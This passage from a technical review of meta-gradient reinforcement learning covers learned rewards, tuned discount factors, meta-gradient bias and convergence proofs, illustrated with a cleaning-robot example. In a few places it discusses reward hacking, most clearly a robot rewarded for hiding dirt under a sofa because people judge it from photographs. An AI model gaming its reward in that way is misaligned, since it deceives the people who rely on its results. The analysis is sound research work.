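Tuning γ also leaves the agent little room for exploitation. Whatever the value of γ, the robot gets no reward for vacuuming a clean hallway unless the task reward already provides one. Bootstrapping is an exception, because the return then includes value estimates and an agent can pursue states whose value it overestimates. The outer loop can also be misled by value estimates that are too high. Cho and colleagues have only recorded data, so their outer loop relies on learned value estimates. The average score was 78.8 when the outer loop simply favoured updates with higher estimated value, and 83.0 when it also penalised updates in regions where the estimates change sharply. Tuning γ doesn't help with a faulty task reward either, because both loops use that reward.

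Stability is the weakest point, even when only one number is tuned. When γ changes, the value function is left estimating the wrong quantity. To handle this, Xu and colleagues gave γ to the policy and value networks as an extra input, so that the networks could learn what to do at different horizons. Without that input, the median score from human starts fell from 267.9% to 183%, below the untuned baseline. When Zahavy and colleagues tuned γ alone, removing the input lowered the score only slightly, from 243% to 240%. Adding it to STACX lowered the score from 364% to about 307%, and they did not establish why.

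Fixed reference values can also fail to keep the outer loop stable. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, point out that the outer objective uses γ′ but is often computed with a value function trained for the current γ. If γ is lower than γ′ and rewards are positive, that function's estimates are too low. Actions whose rewards come later then look worse than they are, and the meta-gradient lowers γ further. In a small test that required a long horizon, they deliberately started γ too low, at 0.95, and the standard agents never recovered. Adding a second value function trained with γ′ solved the problem. In the game Snake, agents reached the maximum score either way, but sooner with the correction.

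### From two numbers to a network

Settings tuned as separate numbers hold almost no memory of what worked before. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (Luketina, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a grid with two objects, worth 1 and −1, whose values swapped every 100,000 steps. After each swap the agent had to explore again. An agent with a fixed exploration weight scored 1.24, and one whose weight was tuned by meta-gradient scored 1.29. When a small network set the weight from the agent's recent rewards, the score was 1.58, because the network could learn to increase exploration whenever rewards dropped.

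The exploration weight is still a single number that a person can plot, but a network now computes it from the reward history. To predict what the agent will do after an unfamiliar change, a person would have to know how the network responds to new reward histories.

A return produced by a network is harder to constrain and check than one with a tuned γ. A designer can start γ at a known good value, keep it within bounds and compare it with a few fixed alternatives, as Xu and colleagues did with four training runs per game. A network's weights have no obvious safe range and too many possible values to try them all. The task reward is also no longer a fixed part of the return, because the network can ignore it or reverse its sign. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hand-written return with a network,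 and learning was slower and less stable without an extra term that pushed the network's outputs to agree with one another over time. The paper analysed what the network had learned on Atari only by measuring how far its output was from a standard return.

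## Errors in the meta-gradient, and what convergence proofs cover

Computing the exact meta-gradient would require tracing a meta-parameter's effect through every later update in the agent's lifetime and averaging over all the experience the agent might have had. Practical systems trace the effect through a few updates and use one batch of experience. These approximations cause errors, but removing them also introduces errors of other kinds.

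### A bonus that pays off late

Suppose the cleaning robot can spend an evening in the hallway, for a task reward of 1, or in the cellar, for a task reward of 4 if it manages to clean the room and 0 if it fails. It chooses the cellar with probability p and succeeds there with probability s, so its average score is

J = (1 − p) + 4ps

At first p is 0.2 and s is 0, which gives a score of 0.8. The learned reward adds a bonus η for each visit to the cellar, and the inner learner climbs J + ηp in steps of size 0.1:

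p ← p + 0.1 (4s − 1 + η)

s ← s + 0.1 (4p)

Each update uses the old values of p and s, and both have to stay between 0 and 1.

Without a bonus, the robot goes to the cellar less and less. After three updates it never goes, and its score stays at 1. A bonus of 1 makes up for the lost hallway reward, so the robot keeps practising. After seven updates it cleans the cellar every evening and scores 4.

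| Updates | Score, no bonus | Score, bonus of 1 | Derivative of the score at a bonus of 1 | Running total of the derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.86 | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | −0.035 | −0.103 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.146 | +0.043 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.19 | +0.616 | +0.659 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.61 | +1.685 | +2.344 |

*An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) defines the outer objective as the sum of the scores after each of K updates. The last column gives the meta-gradient of that sum. With K = 1 it is −0.068 for any bonus between 0 and 1, because s is 0.08 after one update whatever the bonus. An outer loop that restarts the robot each time and uses K = 1 will therefore lower the bonus to zero. With K = 3 or more, the meta-gradient is positive and the bonus remains.

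An outer loop that adjusts the bonus during training, one update at a time, gets the timing wrong. Its meta-gradient is 0.1(4s − 1), which is negative until s passes 0.25, so the loop lowers the bonus while the robot is still unskilled and raises it once the cellar is worth visiting without the bonus.

Looking further ahead, with a larger K, does not always help. If the bonus starts at 0, the meta-gradient is negative for every K, because it measures only the effect of a small change in the bonus, and the robot needs a much larger one to keep practising.

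### Truncation

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, measured the harm done by looking only a short way ahead. They tuned learning rates for ordinary loss minimisation, without rewards. Their test problem was a bowl-shaped loss in 1,000 dimensions, steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, with noise in every gradient. Lowering the learning rate damps the jitter in the steep directions, which reduces the loss at once, but it also nearly stops progress in the flat directions, where most of the later improvement has to come from.

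Wu and colleagues compared learning-rate schedules on a problem with noise. After 250 steps, the loss was 63.86 with a greedy schedule, which chose the best learning rate for the next step alone. It was 42.19 with a constant learning rate and 4.25 with a schedule optimised for the final loss. Without the noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimised one. They also trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. The schedule chosen for its results after 100 steps left the training loss at 20,000 steps more than a thousand times higher than the schedule chosen for 20,000 steps.

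Wu and colleagues carefully optimised each short-term objective, so these failures did not come from a badly estimated gradient. They warn that a better optimiser could make the final result worse, because it would follow the short-term objective more closely.

The same reasoning suggests that a truncated outer loop will favour rewards whose benefits appear immediately, as in the robot example. Some evidence for this in reinforcement learning comes from Vuorio and colleagues, who trained a small network to set an agent's exploration weight in a grid where two objects swapped their rewards every 6,400 steps. The number of updates they differentiated through largely determined which solution the outer loop reached.

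### Bias and noise from sampled experience

A larger bonus changes the policy, which changes the experience the agent collects and therefore its later updates. Most meta-gradient systems omit this effect because they differentiate through the recorded updates but treat the recorded experience as fixed. Vuorio et al. list the methods of Xu et al., Zheng et al. and Flennerhag et al. among these systems.

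A correction term can restore the missing effect by multiplying each later return by the derivative of the log-probability of all the earlier experience. The estimate is then right on average but noisy, because the term credits every earlier episode with every later return, and most of those returns had little to do with that episode. The noise from this term grows when the inner learner uses larger batches, which normally reduce noise.

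Vuorio and colleagues measured both problems on bandits, simple tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The outer loop tuned one learning rate for the early part of training and one for the late part. These learning rates drifted away from a local optimum without the correction, but converged to it with the correction. However, the corrected estimate over a full lifetime had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than the uncorrected one-update estimate, partly because the one-update estimate is about ten times smaller than the true gradient.

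Noise in the inner updates also causes bias, because the average of a curved function differs from the function at the average. Suppose noisy training leaves the robot with p and s both at 0.2 in half of all runs and both at 0.6 in the other half. The average of 4ps is then 0.8, but at the average values of p and s it is only 0.64. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* proves that the resulting error is at most

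C [ (1 + αc)^K − 1 ] σ / (c √n)

where α is the learning rate, σ is the noise in an inner update, n is the number of episodes behind each update, and C and c depend on how sharply the objectives curve. Four times as many episodes halve this bound, while every extra update K makes it grow faster.

The same paper tested a learned reward directly, in a small random environment where the outer loop adjusted a table of extra rewards. The accuracy of the meta-gradient depended on how the program computed second derivatives. After one inner update, plain automatic differentiation matched the exact meta-gradient about as well as a corrected method did. After five updates, plain differentiation correlated poorly with the exact meta-gradient, while the corrected method's correlation was still fairly high. The correction also improved scores on Atari games when the outer loop tuned γ and λ through three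 updates.

Vuorio and colleagues argue that corrections of this kind add bias. The two papers disagree because they measure bias against different targets. *A Theoretical Understanding* assumes that the inner learner takes the average update, as if it had unlimited data. Vuorio and colleagues assume that it takes the noisy update it actually computes, and plain automatic differentiation is already correct for that update. Real agents take noisy updates, so the second target is more relevant, although the Atari results suggest that the correction can still help in practice.

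### Exploding gradients

Differentiating through more updates reduces truncation bias, but each update multiplies the effects of earlier ones. In the robot example, one update can multiply an existing change in p and s by 1.4. Over 20 updates, the change would grow by a factor of about 840 if p and s had no upper limit. This growth is what makes a small early bonus worthwhile, but it magnifies errors at the same rate. If the factor is below 1, the effect of an early change shrinks instead.

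In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tried to train a simulated walking robot called Ant by differentiating through 400 steps of physics. They were training a policy, not a learned reward, but a meta-gradient involves the same long chain of multiplications. No setting they tried produced a useful policy, even when they capped the size of the gradient. When they cut the chain into shorter pieces, the robot learned to walk only within a narrow range of lengths. With pieces shorter than that, it typically lunged a small distance and stopped, and with longer ones training failed altogether. PPO, a policy gradient method that does not differentiate through the physics, easily outperformed all of these versions.

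In experiments that differentiated through a network's training to improve its update rule, the variance of the meta-gradient rose with the number of updates. The rise was modest for some values of the rule's parameters and exponential for others. Averaging over N runs reduces the noise only by a factor of √N, so the number of runs needed to offset exponential growth also rises exponentially.

### A moving target

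Even with an exact meta-gradient, the inner learner's value estimates would lag behind a changing reward, because they always reflect some mixture of old rewards. If each update removes a tenth of the estimate's error and the reward drifts steadily, the estimate stays about ten updates behind. The outer loop then evaluates the new reward using a policy that partly reflects the old ones.

Luketina and colleagues tested a related case, in which the environment's own reward changed and the outer loop tuned exploration. They varied how often two objects in a grid swapped reward values. When the objects swapped every 25,000 steps, none of the meta-gradient methods beat a fixed exploration weight. The version whose network received the most information (recent rewards, prediction errors and value estimates) kept a significant advantage at swap intervals as short as 50,000 steps.

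A learned reward usually changes in small steps, and a designer can slow the outer loop down, so these figures do not apply directly. They do suggest that the benefit disappears if the target changes too fast for both loops to track.

### Remedies

The second value function that Bonnet and colleagues introduced corrects the bias from using values learned at the wrong discount factor. If every step gives a reward of 1, for example, the value learned at a discount factor of 0.95 is 20, while the correct value at 0.99 is 100. The correction adds little computation because it needs only one more output on an existing network, but it doesn't correct for truncation or noise in the sampled experience.

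Flennerhag and colleagues' bootstrapped meta-gradients address truncation. The system runs K updates, continues for some further updates, and then takes one last step on the outer objective. The resulting policy is a fixed target, and the outer loop changes the meta-parameters so that the first K updates end closer to it. The outer loop doesn't differentiate through the extra updates, so it avoids the long chain of multiplications. This method also needs the second value function. Without it, the method failed Bonnet and colleagues' small test, as the standard method did.

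With a bonus of 1 and K = 1, the robot's p is 0.20 after the first update. Four further updates and a final step without the bonus bring it to 0.66, which serves as the target. A larger bonus would bring p closer to the target, so the outer loop raises the bonus, whereas the ordinary one-step meta-gradient lowers it.

However, this target depends on the current reward and can reinforce a bad one. Suppose nothing in the cellar is ever worth cleaning and the bonus is 2. With this bonus, each update raises the robot's p by 0.1, so p is 0.3 after the first update and 0.7 after four more. The final step, on the true score, lowers it to 0.6. Because this target is above 0.3, the outer loop raises the useless bonus further. Without the four extra updates, the target would be 0.2 and the bonus would fall. The designer can also use a different update rule to produce the target.

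Flennerhag and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, suitable targets improve the score after K updates, in some cases by more than the standard meta-gradient does. The proof does not cover the rest of the agent's lifetime. In Luketina and colleagues' grid, the improvement over standard meta-gradients was small when the exploration weight was a single number (1.32 against 1.29) and larger when a network set it from recent rewards (1.74 against 1.58).

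Evolution strategies avoid differentiating through the inner learner. They try random changes to the meta-parameters, train an agent with each, and move towards the changes that led to high scores. This can find improvements that following the derivative would miss. Suppose the search starts from a bonus of 0 and tries 1 and −1. Over five updates, the robot's scores total 5.59 with the positive bonus and 5.00 with the negative one, so the search raises the bonus, although following the exact derivative at 0 would lower it.

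Metz and colleagues recommend methods such as evolution strategies when gradients explode, because comparing whole runs smooths a jagged objective. These methods need more computation as the number of meta-parameters grows, a serious drawback for a reward network. In Vuorio and colleagues' bandit experiments, evolution strategies had lower variance than the corrected meta-gradient over a full lifetime. In their grid environment, however, the outer loop learned quickly but then moved away from the good solution it had found. They concluded that none of the estimators they tested was good enough to train complicated sets of meta-parameters.

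### Proofs for bi-level reinforcement learning

Convergence proofs ask whether an outer loop eventually settles. Recent ones mostly study rewards learned from people's choices. The policy produces pairs of behaviours, a person picks the better of each pair, and the outer loop adjusts the reward to predict these choices. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B with probability

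1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

where R_A and R_B are the total learned rewards of the two behaviours. Changing the reward also changes the policy, and so changes which behaviours people get to compare.

The proofs show that the outer loop reaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the outer objective is close to zero. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) shows that the average squared gradient falls to a level proportional to ε, a number chosen in advance. Halving ε takes four times as many samples if the number of samples needed grows as ε⁻², and eight times as many if it grows as ε⁻³. These growth rates do not give the number of episodes a particular system needs.

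PARL, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues, uses calculus to find how a small change in the reward would change the best policy, without tracing the policy's updates. The formula holds at the best policy for a given reward, and it requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every policy weight. According to *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, PARL is proven to converge in about 1/ε outer steps if each reward has a single best policy. The proof does not establish how many samples are needed, and Gaur and colleagues add that it assumes the necessary derivatives are available.

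Penalty methods avoid second derivatives by comparing two policies. One maximises the learned reward, and the other maximises the learned reward plus a small multiple c of the outer objective. The difference between them, divided by c, estimates how the policy would respond to a change in the reward. This estimate is inaccurate if c is large, but a small c magnifies noise. For example, if the two policies are each measured with an independent error of about 0.1 and c is 0.01, the estimate has an error of about 14.

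Shen and colleagues proved convergence for a penalty method in environments with a finite number of states and actions, where a policy can be a table with a separate entry for each state. A 2025 penalty method by Gaur and others extended the result to continuous states and actions, at a sample cost of about ε⁻³. That proof relied on a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. For an objective J with maximum J*, the condition is

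‖∇J(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ (J* − J(θ))

for some positive number μ. It means that the gradient can be small only where the objective is nearly as high as it can get, so there are no bad places to get stuck. The cleaning robot violates it. At p = 0 and s = 0.25, both derivatives of its score are zero, yet the score is 1 and the maximum is 4. Gaur and colleagues give a counterexample of their own, with a smooth policy that gives every action some probability. (The two 2026 papers have the same three authors but describe the 2025 assumption differently, one placing it on the outer objective and the other on the inner one.)

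The *Hypergradient* paper, from July 2026, lowers the sample cost to about ε⁻² by using entropy regularisation, which pays the agent a little for keeping its choices random. Without limits on what the policy can represent, the best policy then has a known form:

π(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / τ )

where Q is the long-run value of the action, including the payment for randomness, and τ sets the size of that payment. If two actions have values of 1 and 2 and τ is 1, the agent chooses them 27% and 73% of the time. Because the formula is known, so is the way the best policy changes with the reward. The derivative is nearly the same expression that PGRD used to differentiate through its planner, and it does not need the matrix of second derivatives. The proof covers continuous states and actions and drops the 2025 method's PL condition. A policy network may be unable to represent the ideal policy exactly,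 and the meta-gradient then has an error that depends on how far off the network is.

Gaur and colleagues' paper, from November 2026, reaches the same rate for a system closer to those used in practice. The reward, the policy and the value estimates all change together, so the outer loop does not wait for the inner learner to finish. The method evaluates both policies on the same trajectories so that most of the noise cancels, which stops small values of c from magnifying it. The policy is a multilayer network of a specified design, and the rate accounts for training the value estimates.

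Gaur and colleagues' proof needs a longer list of assumptions. A penalty discourages the inner learner from moving away from a fixed reference policy, and it must be strong enough to give the learner's objective a single peak near that policy. The network must respond in sufficiently varied ways at the start of training, the value estimator must be able to represent the correct values, and the number of actions must be finite. Under these assumptions, they prove that training stays near the reference policy with high probability. The result concerns the best policy in that neighbourhood, which may not be the best overall.

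| Method | States and policies | Main assumption | Sample cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | Continuous | One best policy for each reward | Not given |
| Shen and colleagues | Finite, tabular | Finite states and actions | Not given |
| 2025 penalty method | Continuous | PL condition | About ε⁻³ |
| *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* | Continuous | Entropy regularisation, network close to the ideal policy | About ε⁻² |
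| Gaur and colleagues | Continuous states, finite actions, specified neural policies | Strong penalty for leaving a reference policy | About ε⁻² |

### What a stationary point leaves open

A stationary point can be a poor solution. If the cleaning robot's bonus is below −1, it gives up on the cellar at the first update. Changing the bonus slightly does not affect this, so the meta-gradient is exactly zero, and the robot scores 1 when it could score 4.

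The reward problem has a single answer in special cases. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) covers a model that predicts numbers from noisy data, where both the data and the predictions are normally distributed. The reward was the negative of a weighted squared error, and the outer objective was the probability the model gave to the real data. When the model predicts one number, the only optimal weight on the squared error is λ/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise and λ is the weight on randomness. This reward is easy to interpret because noisier data lead to a milder penalty for errors. But if the model predicts several numbers and has to use the same spread for all of them, many different rewards are equally good.

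These proofs also evaluate a reward by the policy that is best under it, at least locally, and not by how quickly the agent learns. For the cleaning robot, the best policy overall is to clean the cellar every evening, whenever the bonus is above −3. An outer objective based on that policy would score a bonus of 0 and a bonus of 1 equally, although only the bonus of 1 gets this learner to clean the cellar every evening. A proof about the best policy therefore has little bearing on a meta-gradient computed through a few updates of a learner that is still training.

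Convergence also does not show that the outer objective is the right one. Gaur and colleagues state that their analysis does not need the model of people's preferences to be correct. If people compare photographs of the house, the robot that pushes dirt under the sofa wins the comparison. The outer loop can then converge to a reward for hiding dirt, which is consistent with the theorem.

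## Learned intrinsic rewards: from single games to whole lifetimes

PGRD worked only for agents that plan. In 2018 Zheng and colleagues derived a meta-gradient for agents that learn a policy network, which a reward can affect only through the updates it causes. Their method, LIRPG (learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient), uses a second neural network to give the agent an extra reward for every action, and trains it alongside the agent.

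### Two updates from one episode

LIRPG multiplies the learned reward r_η(s, a) by a weight w and adds it to the task reward. After an episode, the inner loop takes an ordinary policy gradient step on the sum:

θ′ = θ + α G ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

where G is the return from time t onwards, counting both rewards. The outer loop then adjusts the reward network to raise J, the task return alone:

η′ = η + β (∂J/∂θ′) (∂θ′/∂η)

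The factor ∂J/∂θ′ is a policy gradient for the updated policy, computed from task rewards only. The other factor comes from differentiating the inner update, in which η appears only through the learned part of the return:

∂θ′/∂η = α w [ Σ γ^(i−t) ∂r_η(sᵢ, aᵢ)/∂η ] ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum runs over all steps i from t to the end of the episode. Suppose the cleaning robot turns left in the hallway and earns the kitchen's reward of 3 ten steps later. A higher learned reward at any of those ten steps would have made the left turn more likely, and the left turn led to a high task return. The outer loop therefore raises the learned reward along the route, so the robot gets some reward almost at once the next time it turns left.

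Strictly, estimating ∂J/∂θ′ requires a new episode with the updated policy. LIRPG avoids collecting one by reusing the old episode and reweighting its actions. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the updated policy would choose it with probability 0.3, the action counts one and a half times. The drawback is that LIRPG uses the same episode to update the policy and to evaluate the update, so a return that was high by luck can count in favour of the learned reward twice.

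### One step by hand

Suppose an agent has two actions, a and b, and every episode lasts one step. It chooses a with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 at θ = 0. The task reward is 1 for a and 0 for b. The learned reward is η for a and 0 for b, with a weight of 1. Averaged over the agent's choices, the inner update is

θ′ = θ + α (1 + η) p(1 − p)

If p′ is the probability of a after this update, the task score is p′, and its derivative with respect to η is

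∂J/∂η = α × p(1 − p) × p′(1 − p′)

If θ and η start at 0 and α is 1, then p(1 − p) is 0.25, θ′ is 0.25, and the agent now chooses *a* 56% of the time. The derivative is 0.25 × 0.246, or 0.0615. With an outer learning rate β of 1, η rises to 0.0615.

The derivative is positive for every value of η, so the outer loop never reaches an optimal value. If each round began with a fresh agent at p = 0.5, η would grow without limit, though ever more slowly. In LIRPG the same agent keeps learning, and the derivative shrinks as its policy converges. With η still at 0, the derivative would be 0.0075 at p = 0.9 and 0.0001 at p = 0.99.

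The final value of η therefore depends on the details of training. If both loops take small steps, dividing the outer update by the inner one gives (1 + η) dη = β dp. As p goes from 0.5 to 1, η approaches

√(1 + β) − 1

This is 0.41 for a β of 1, and 2 for a β of 8. If the agent chose action a 99% of the time at the start, η would end at only 0.01 with a β of 1. Action a is worth exactly 1 more than b in all these cases, so the size of the learned reward shows how strongly the outer loop pushed before the agent settled, not what the action is worth.

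Here the learned reward changes the speed of learning. An η of 1 doubles the inner update, just as doubling the learning rate would. In LIRPG the reward network's last layer keeps every output between −1 and 1, so the reward cannot grow without limit even if the derivative stays positive.

### Atari games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games with A2C, a standard actor-critic agent, training for 50 million steps with five runs per game. Agents with the learned reward scored higher than ordinary A2C agents on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine, on a scale normalised by human scores. A simpler baseline gave the agent a constant bonus for each step it survived, which suits the many games that involve shooting and dodging. LIRPG scored higher than this baseline on every game except Space Invaders and Asterix.

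The comparison with ordinary A2C gave LIRPG an advantage. For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of the weight w and four values of another setting for LIRPG and plotted the best result, but they kept A2C at its default settings. The best of up to 24 noisy results tends to look better than a single result even if the learned reward does nothing, so the smaller gains are weak evidence that it helps.

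The learned reward can outweigh the score even at a small weight, because it arrives at every step. The weights ranged from 0.003 to 0.05, while game rewards went up to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that always received the maximum learned reward would collect a return of 5 at the highest weight, as much as five immediate points.

These runs also provide little evidence about stability, because the learning rates of both loops fell steadily to zero by the last step. The learning curves show only game scores, so readers can't check whether the learned reward kept rising after the score stopped.

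The other experiments used five simulated robots and a different learner, PPO. Zheng and colleagues made the task harder by delivering the accumulated task reward only every 10, 20 or 40 steps, while the learned reward arrived at every step. They did not tune LIRPG separately for each robot. With a 20-step delay, over ten runs, LIRPG significantly improved on PPO for four of the robots and did worse on the fifth, the four-legged Ant.

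They then trained the policy on the learned reward alone. In the two-action example, the first inner update now leaves the agent unchanged because η is 0, and the outer derivative is 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. The agent learns nothing until the outer loop has made η positive, and it would learn the wrong action if η became negative. On the robots, this version matched the combined reward on three tasks, did worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. A bonus for staying alive could not have produced these results, because it does not reward forward movement, so the network must have stored a good deal of information about the task.

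What the reward network stored is much less clear. For each game, the researchers froze the policy and the reward network from a good run, played 100,000 more steps, and plotted the average learned reward for each action beside how often the agent chose it. As expected of an agent trained on those rewards, it chose actions with higher learned rewards more often. The learned reward for most actions also varied widely during play, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions. The plots do not show which situations raised or lowered the reward, so a person who saw them before training could not predict how the agent would play.

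### Practice, and rewards that go out of date

In *How Should an Agent Practice?*, Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues (2020) adapted LIRPG to agents that alternate between matches, which have a task reward, and practice, which has none. During practice, the agent trains only on the learned reward. The outer loop then uses match experience to measure whether the practice update improved the policy.

An experiment by Rajendran and colleagues shows how a good reward depends on what the agent already knows. The agent starts at the left end of a corridor of eight squares with a piece of trash, earns 1 for carrying it to a bin at the right end, and can then return for more. The researchers stopped the agent's learning after match 1 and again after match 200, and each time continued training the reward network until it converged. After match 1, the practice reward was highest towards the right end,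 whether or not the agent carried trash. By match 200, the agent had mastered the first delivery, and the practice reward was highest at the left end without trash, which the agent could reach only by delivering its trash and coming back.

Both plots are easy to read, but each shows a reward that is good for only one stage of learning. Someone who saw only the first would expect the agent to stay at the right end.

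Rajendran and colleagues also tested practice in Pong, where the agent practised against a wall instead of an opponent, and in PacMan, where it practised in a maze without ghosts. For a given number of matches, practice with the learned reward helped in both games. Practice with a fixed random reward network did very poorly, which suggests that the benefit came from the meta-gradient. In Pong, practice helped more than spending the same time on extra matches, perhaps because it is easier to learn to return the ball against a wall. In PacMan, extra matches helped more because the agent could not learn to avoid ghosts in a maze without them.

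They compared the method with a network that learned to predict the match reward and whose predictions served as the reward during practice. This alternative did worse in Pong. In PacMan it made much faster progress at first, because eating pellets is good practice, but ended slightly behind.

### A reward network that remembers

LIRPG adapts a reward to one agent on one task and must repeat the process for the next. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) returned to the optimal reward problem, in which a single reward function must work for many new agents over their whole lifetimes. They replaced the exhaustive search used in 2009 with a meta-gradient.

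Each lifetime begins with a random policy and a task drawn from a family of tasks. The agent trains only on the learned reward. The reward network is recurrent, so it carries memory from one step to the next, and it receives the agent's entire history of states, actions, task rewards and episode endings. Its output can therefore change during a lifetime even when its weights stay fixed. The agent's policy takes only the current state as input and changes only through policy updates.

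The outer objective is the task reward collected over the lifetime, with later rewards discounted. Zheng and colleagues truncated the meta-gradient after five policy updates. To recover some of the long-term effects, they trained a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function V, to estimate the rest of the lifetime's return from the history so far:

G ≈ rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ V(historyₜ₊ₙ)

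Suppose an agent tries an unknown object in its first episode and gets a reward of −0.3. The history now contains the object's value, so V can rise despite the loss because the agent will avoid the object in later episodes. The outer loop still traces the learned reward's effect on the policy through only five updates, but V lets it credit the resulting actions with benefits that come much later.

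The outer discount factor was 0.99, so the outer loop had an effective horizon of roughly 100 steps. In a task with episodes of at most 10 steps, this covers at least ten episodes.

### Four grid worlds

Zheng and colleagues built four small tasks in which they knew what a good reward should encourage. They trained a reward network on each, then used it to train new agents.

Empty Rooms has four rooms and one invisible goal, which stays in place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new squares until it found the goal, and then to go straight there. Standard exploration bonuses, which reward rarely visited or unpredictable states, kept drawing the agent elsewhere after it had found the goal. The learned reward could stop encouraging exploration once the agent found the goal because every lifetime in its training had exactly one goal.

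In Random ABC, a lifetime is 50 episodes in a room with three objects, and an episode ends when the agent touches one. Each object's reward stays fixed for the lifetime. A's is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, B's from −0.5 to 0, and C's from 0 to 0.5. An agent that always chose C would collect 12.5 on average. An agent that tried A, then C, and then always chose the better one would collect about 19, although its first episode would earn zero on average.

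The learned reward produced nearly this strategy. In one plotted lifetime, the rewards of A, B and C were 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1. The learned reward favoured A in the first episode. In the second it favoured whichever of A and C the agent had not yet tried, and in the third it favoured A again. It discouraged B throughout.

Key-Box adds a key that the agent must collect before it can open any of three boxes. Collecting the key earns no reward, and all positions change every episode, which gives more than 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box. Those trained on the learned reward came close to the best exploration strategy because the reward network had learned across lifetimes that the key is always needed first.

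In Non-stationary ABC, A is worth 1 and C is worth −1, and the two swap every 250 episodes. An agent that has learned to choose A almost every time is slow to switch when C becomes better, because its updates are small. In the two-action example, the update is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when the agent chooses action a 90% of the time but only 0.001 at 99.9%, so the less committed agent can change its policy about 90 times as fast.

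The reward network learned to use this. A few episodes before a swap, it began to give negative rewards for collecting the object that was still the best. The policy became more random, and the agent adapted quickly when the swap came.

At that moment the learned reward penalises the right action, but the penalty is small and brief enough only to loosen the policy. Someone who looked at the reward without knowing both that a swap was coming and how policy gradient agents learn would probably conclude, wrongly, that the reward was faulty or that the agent would start to avoid the object. The penalty also depends on regular swaps. Zheng and colleagues trained and tested the network on the same 250-episode cycle, and with a different cycle it might weaken a good policy for no benefit.

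They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. A reward network that saw only the current step did much worse, since it had no record of which squares the agent had visited or what the objects were worth. Replacing the lifetime return with the return of a single episode hurt performance in every task except Empty Rooms. In Random ABC, for example, an outer loop that uses only single-episode returns penalises the reward network whenever the agent tries A and finds that A is bad.

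### The same reward for different agents

A reward specifies what to achieve and a policy specifies how, so a learned reward might remain useful to an agent with a different body or learning method. Zheng and colleagues tested this in Random ABC by reversing the agent's controls, so that "left" moved it right, and in another test by adding four diagonal moves. The agents in both tests still learned well from the reward because it scored the states they reached, not the actions they took. LIRPG's reward network outputs a separate number for each action, so it would have no output for a new diagonal move.

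The reward also helped Q-learning agents, although the network had trained only with actor-critic agents. This is compatible with Booth and colleagues' finding that changing the algorithm changed the ranking of rewards, because a reward can help several learners without being the best for each, and Zheng and colleagues did not search for the best reward for Q-learning.

Transferring a policy worked better than transferring a learned reward when nothing had changed. RL², an earlier method, trains a recurrent policy across many lifetimes so that it uses its memory of what has happened to adapt to a new task, without further weight updates. On the original version of Random ABC, it did better than the learned reward, mainly because its agents had already learned to navigate the grid, while agents given the learned reward start from a random policy. The learned reward eventually reached a similar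 level. When the controls were reversed, RL² did poorly because its policy had learned the original controls.

Zheng and colleagues kept the reward network's weights fixed while training these new agents. As in the 2009 search, the two loops could not destabilise each other at that stage. But the outer loop also could not have corrected the reward if a new agent had found a way to exploit it.

### Reward networks without a meta-gradient

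LIRPG needs the gradient of the policy, so it works only with policy gradient agents. Devidze's EXPLORS method starts from the same bi-level problem but uses a simpler update for the learned reward, which requires only recordings of the agent's behaviour. The agent can therefore use any learning algorithm.

Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, went further and treated the whole inner loop as a black box. Their reward network is itself a reinforcement learning agent. Its action at each step is the reward it gives the inner learner, sampled around a value the network outputs, and it is rewarded for the inner learner's success at the task. If a higher reward than usual is followed by better performance, the outer loop makes higher rewards more likely in similar situations. The outer loop doesn't differentiate through the inner learner's updates,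 so the inner learner can be as complicated as the designer likes. The training signal may be noisier than a meta-gradient, because the network has to learn by trial and error how its rewards affect learning.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button in varying positions. Each new policy had only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn. The learned reward gave a higher success rate than the benchmark's detailed hand-written reward on all three tasks, while a reward for success alone led to almost no learning. Success rates were just as high on 50 new positions as on the 50 used to train the network. In a harder test with ten kinds of task for training and five new kinds for evaluation, success on the new kinds was considerably lower.

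The reward network received only whether the arm succeeded, but the outer loop still used the detailed, hand-written reward to evaluate the results. Any flaw in that reward would have become a flaw in the outer objective. Pappalardo and colleagues also did not run a meta-gradient method on the same tasks, so their results do not show which approach works better.

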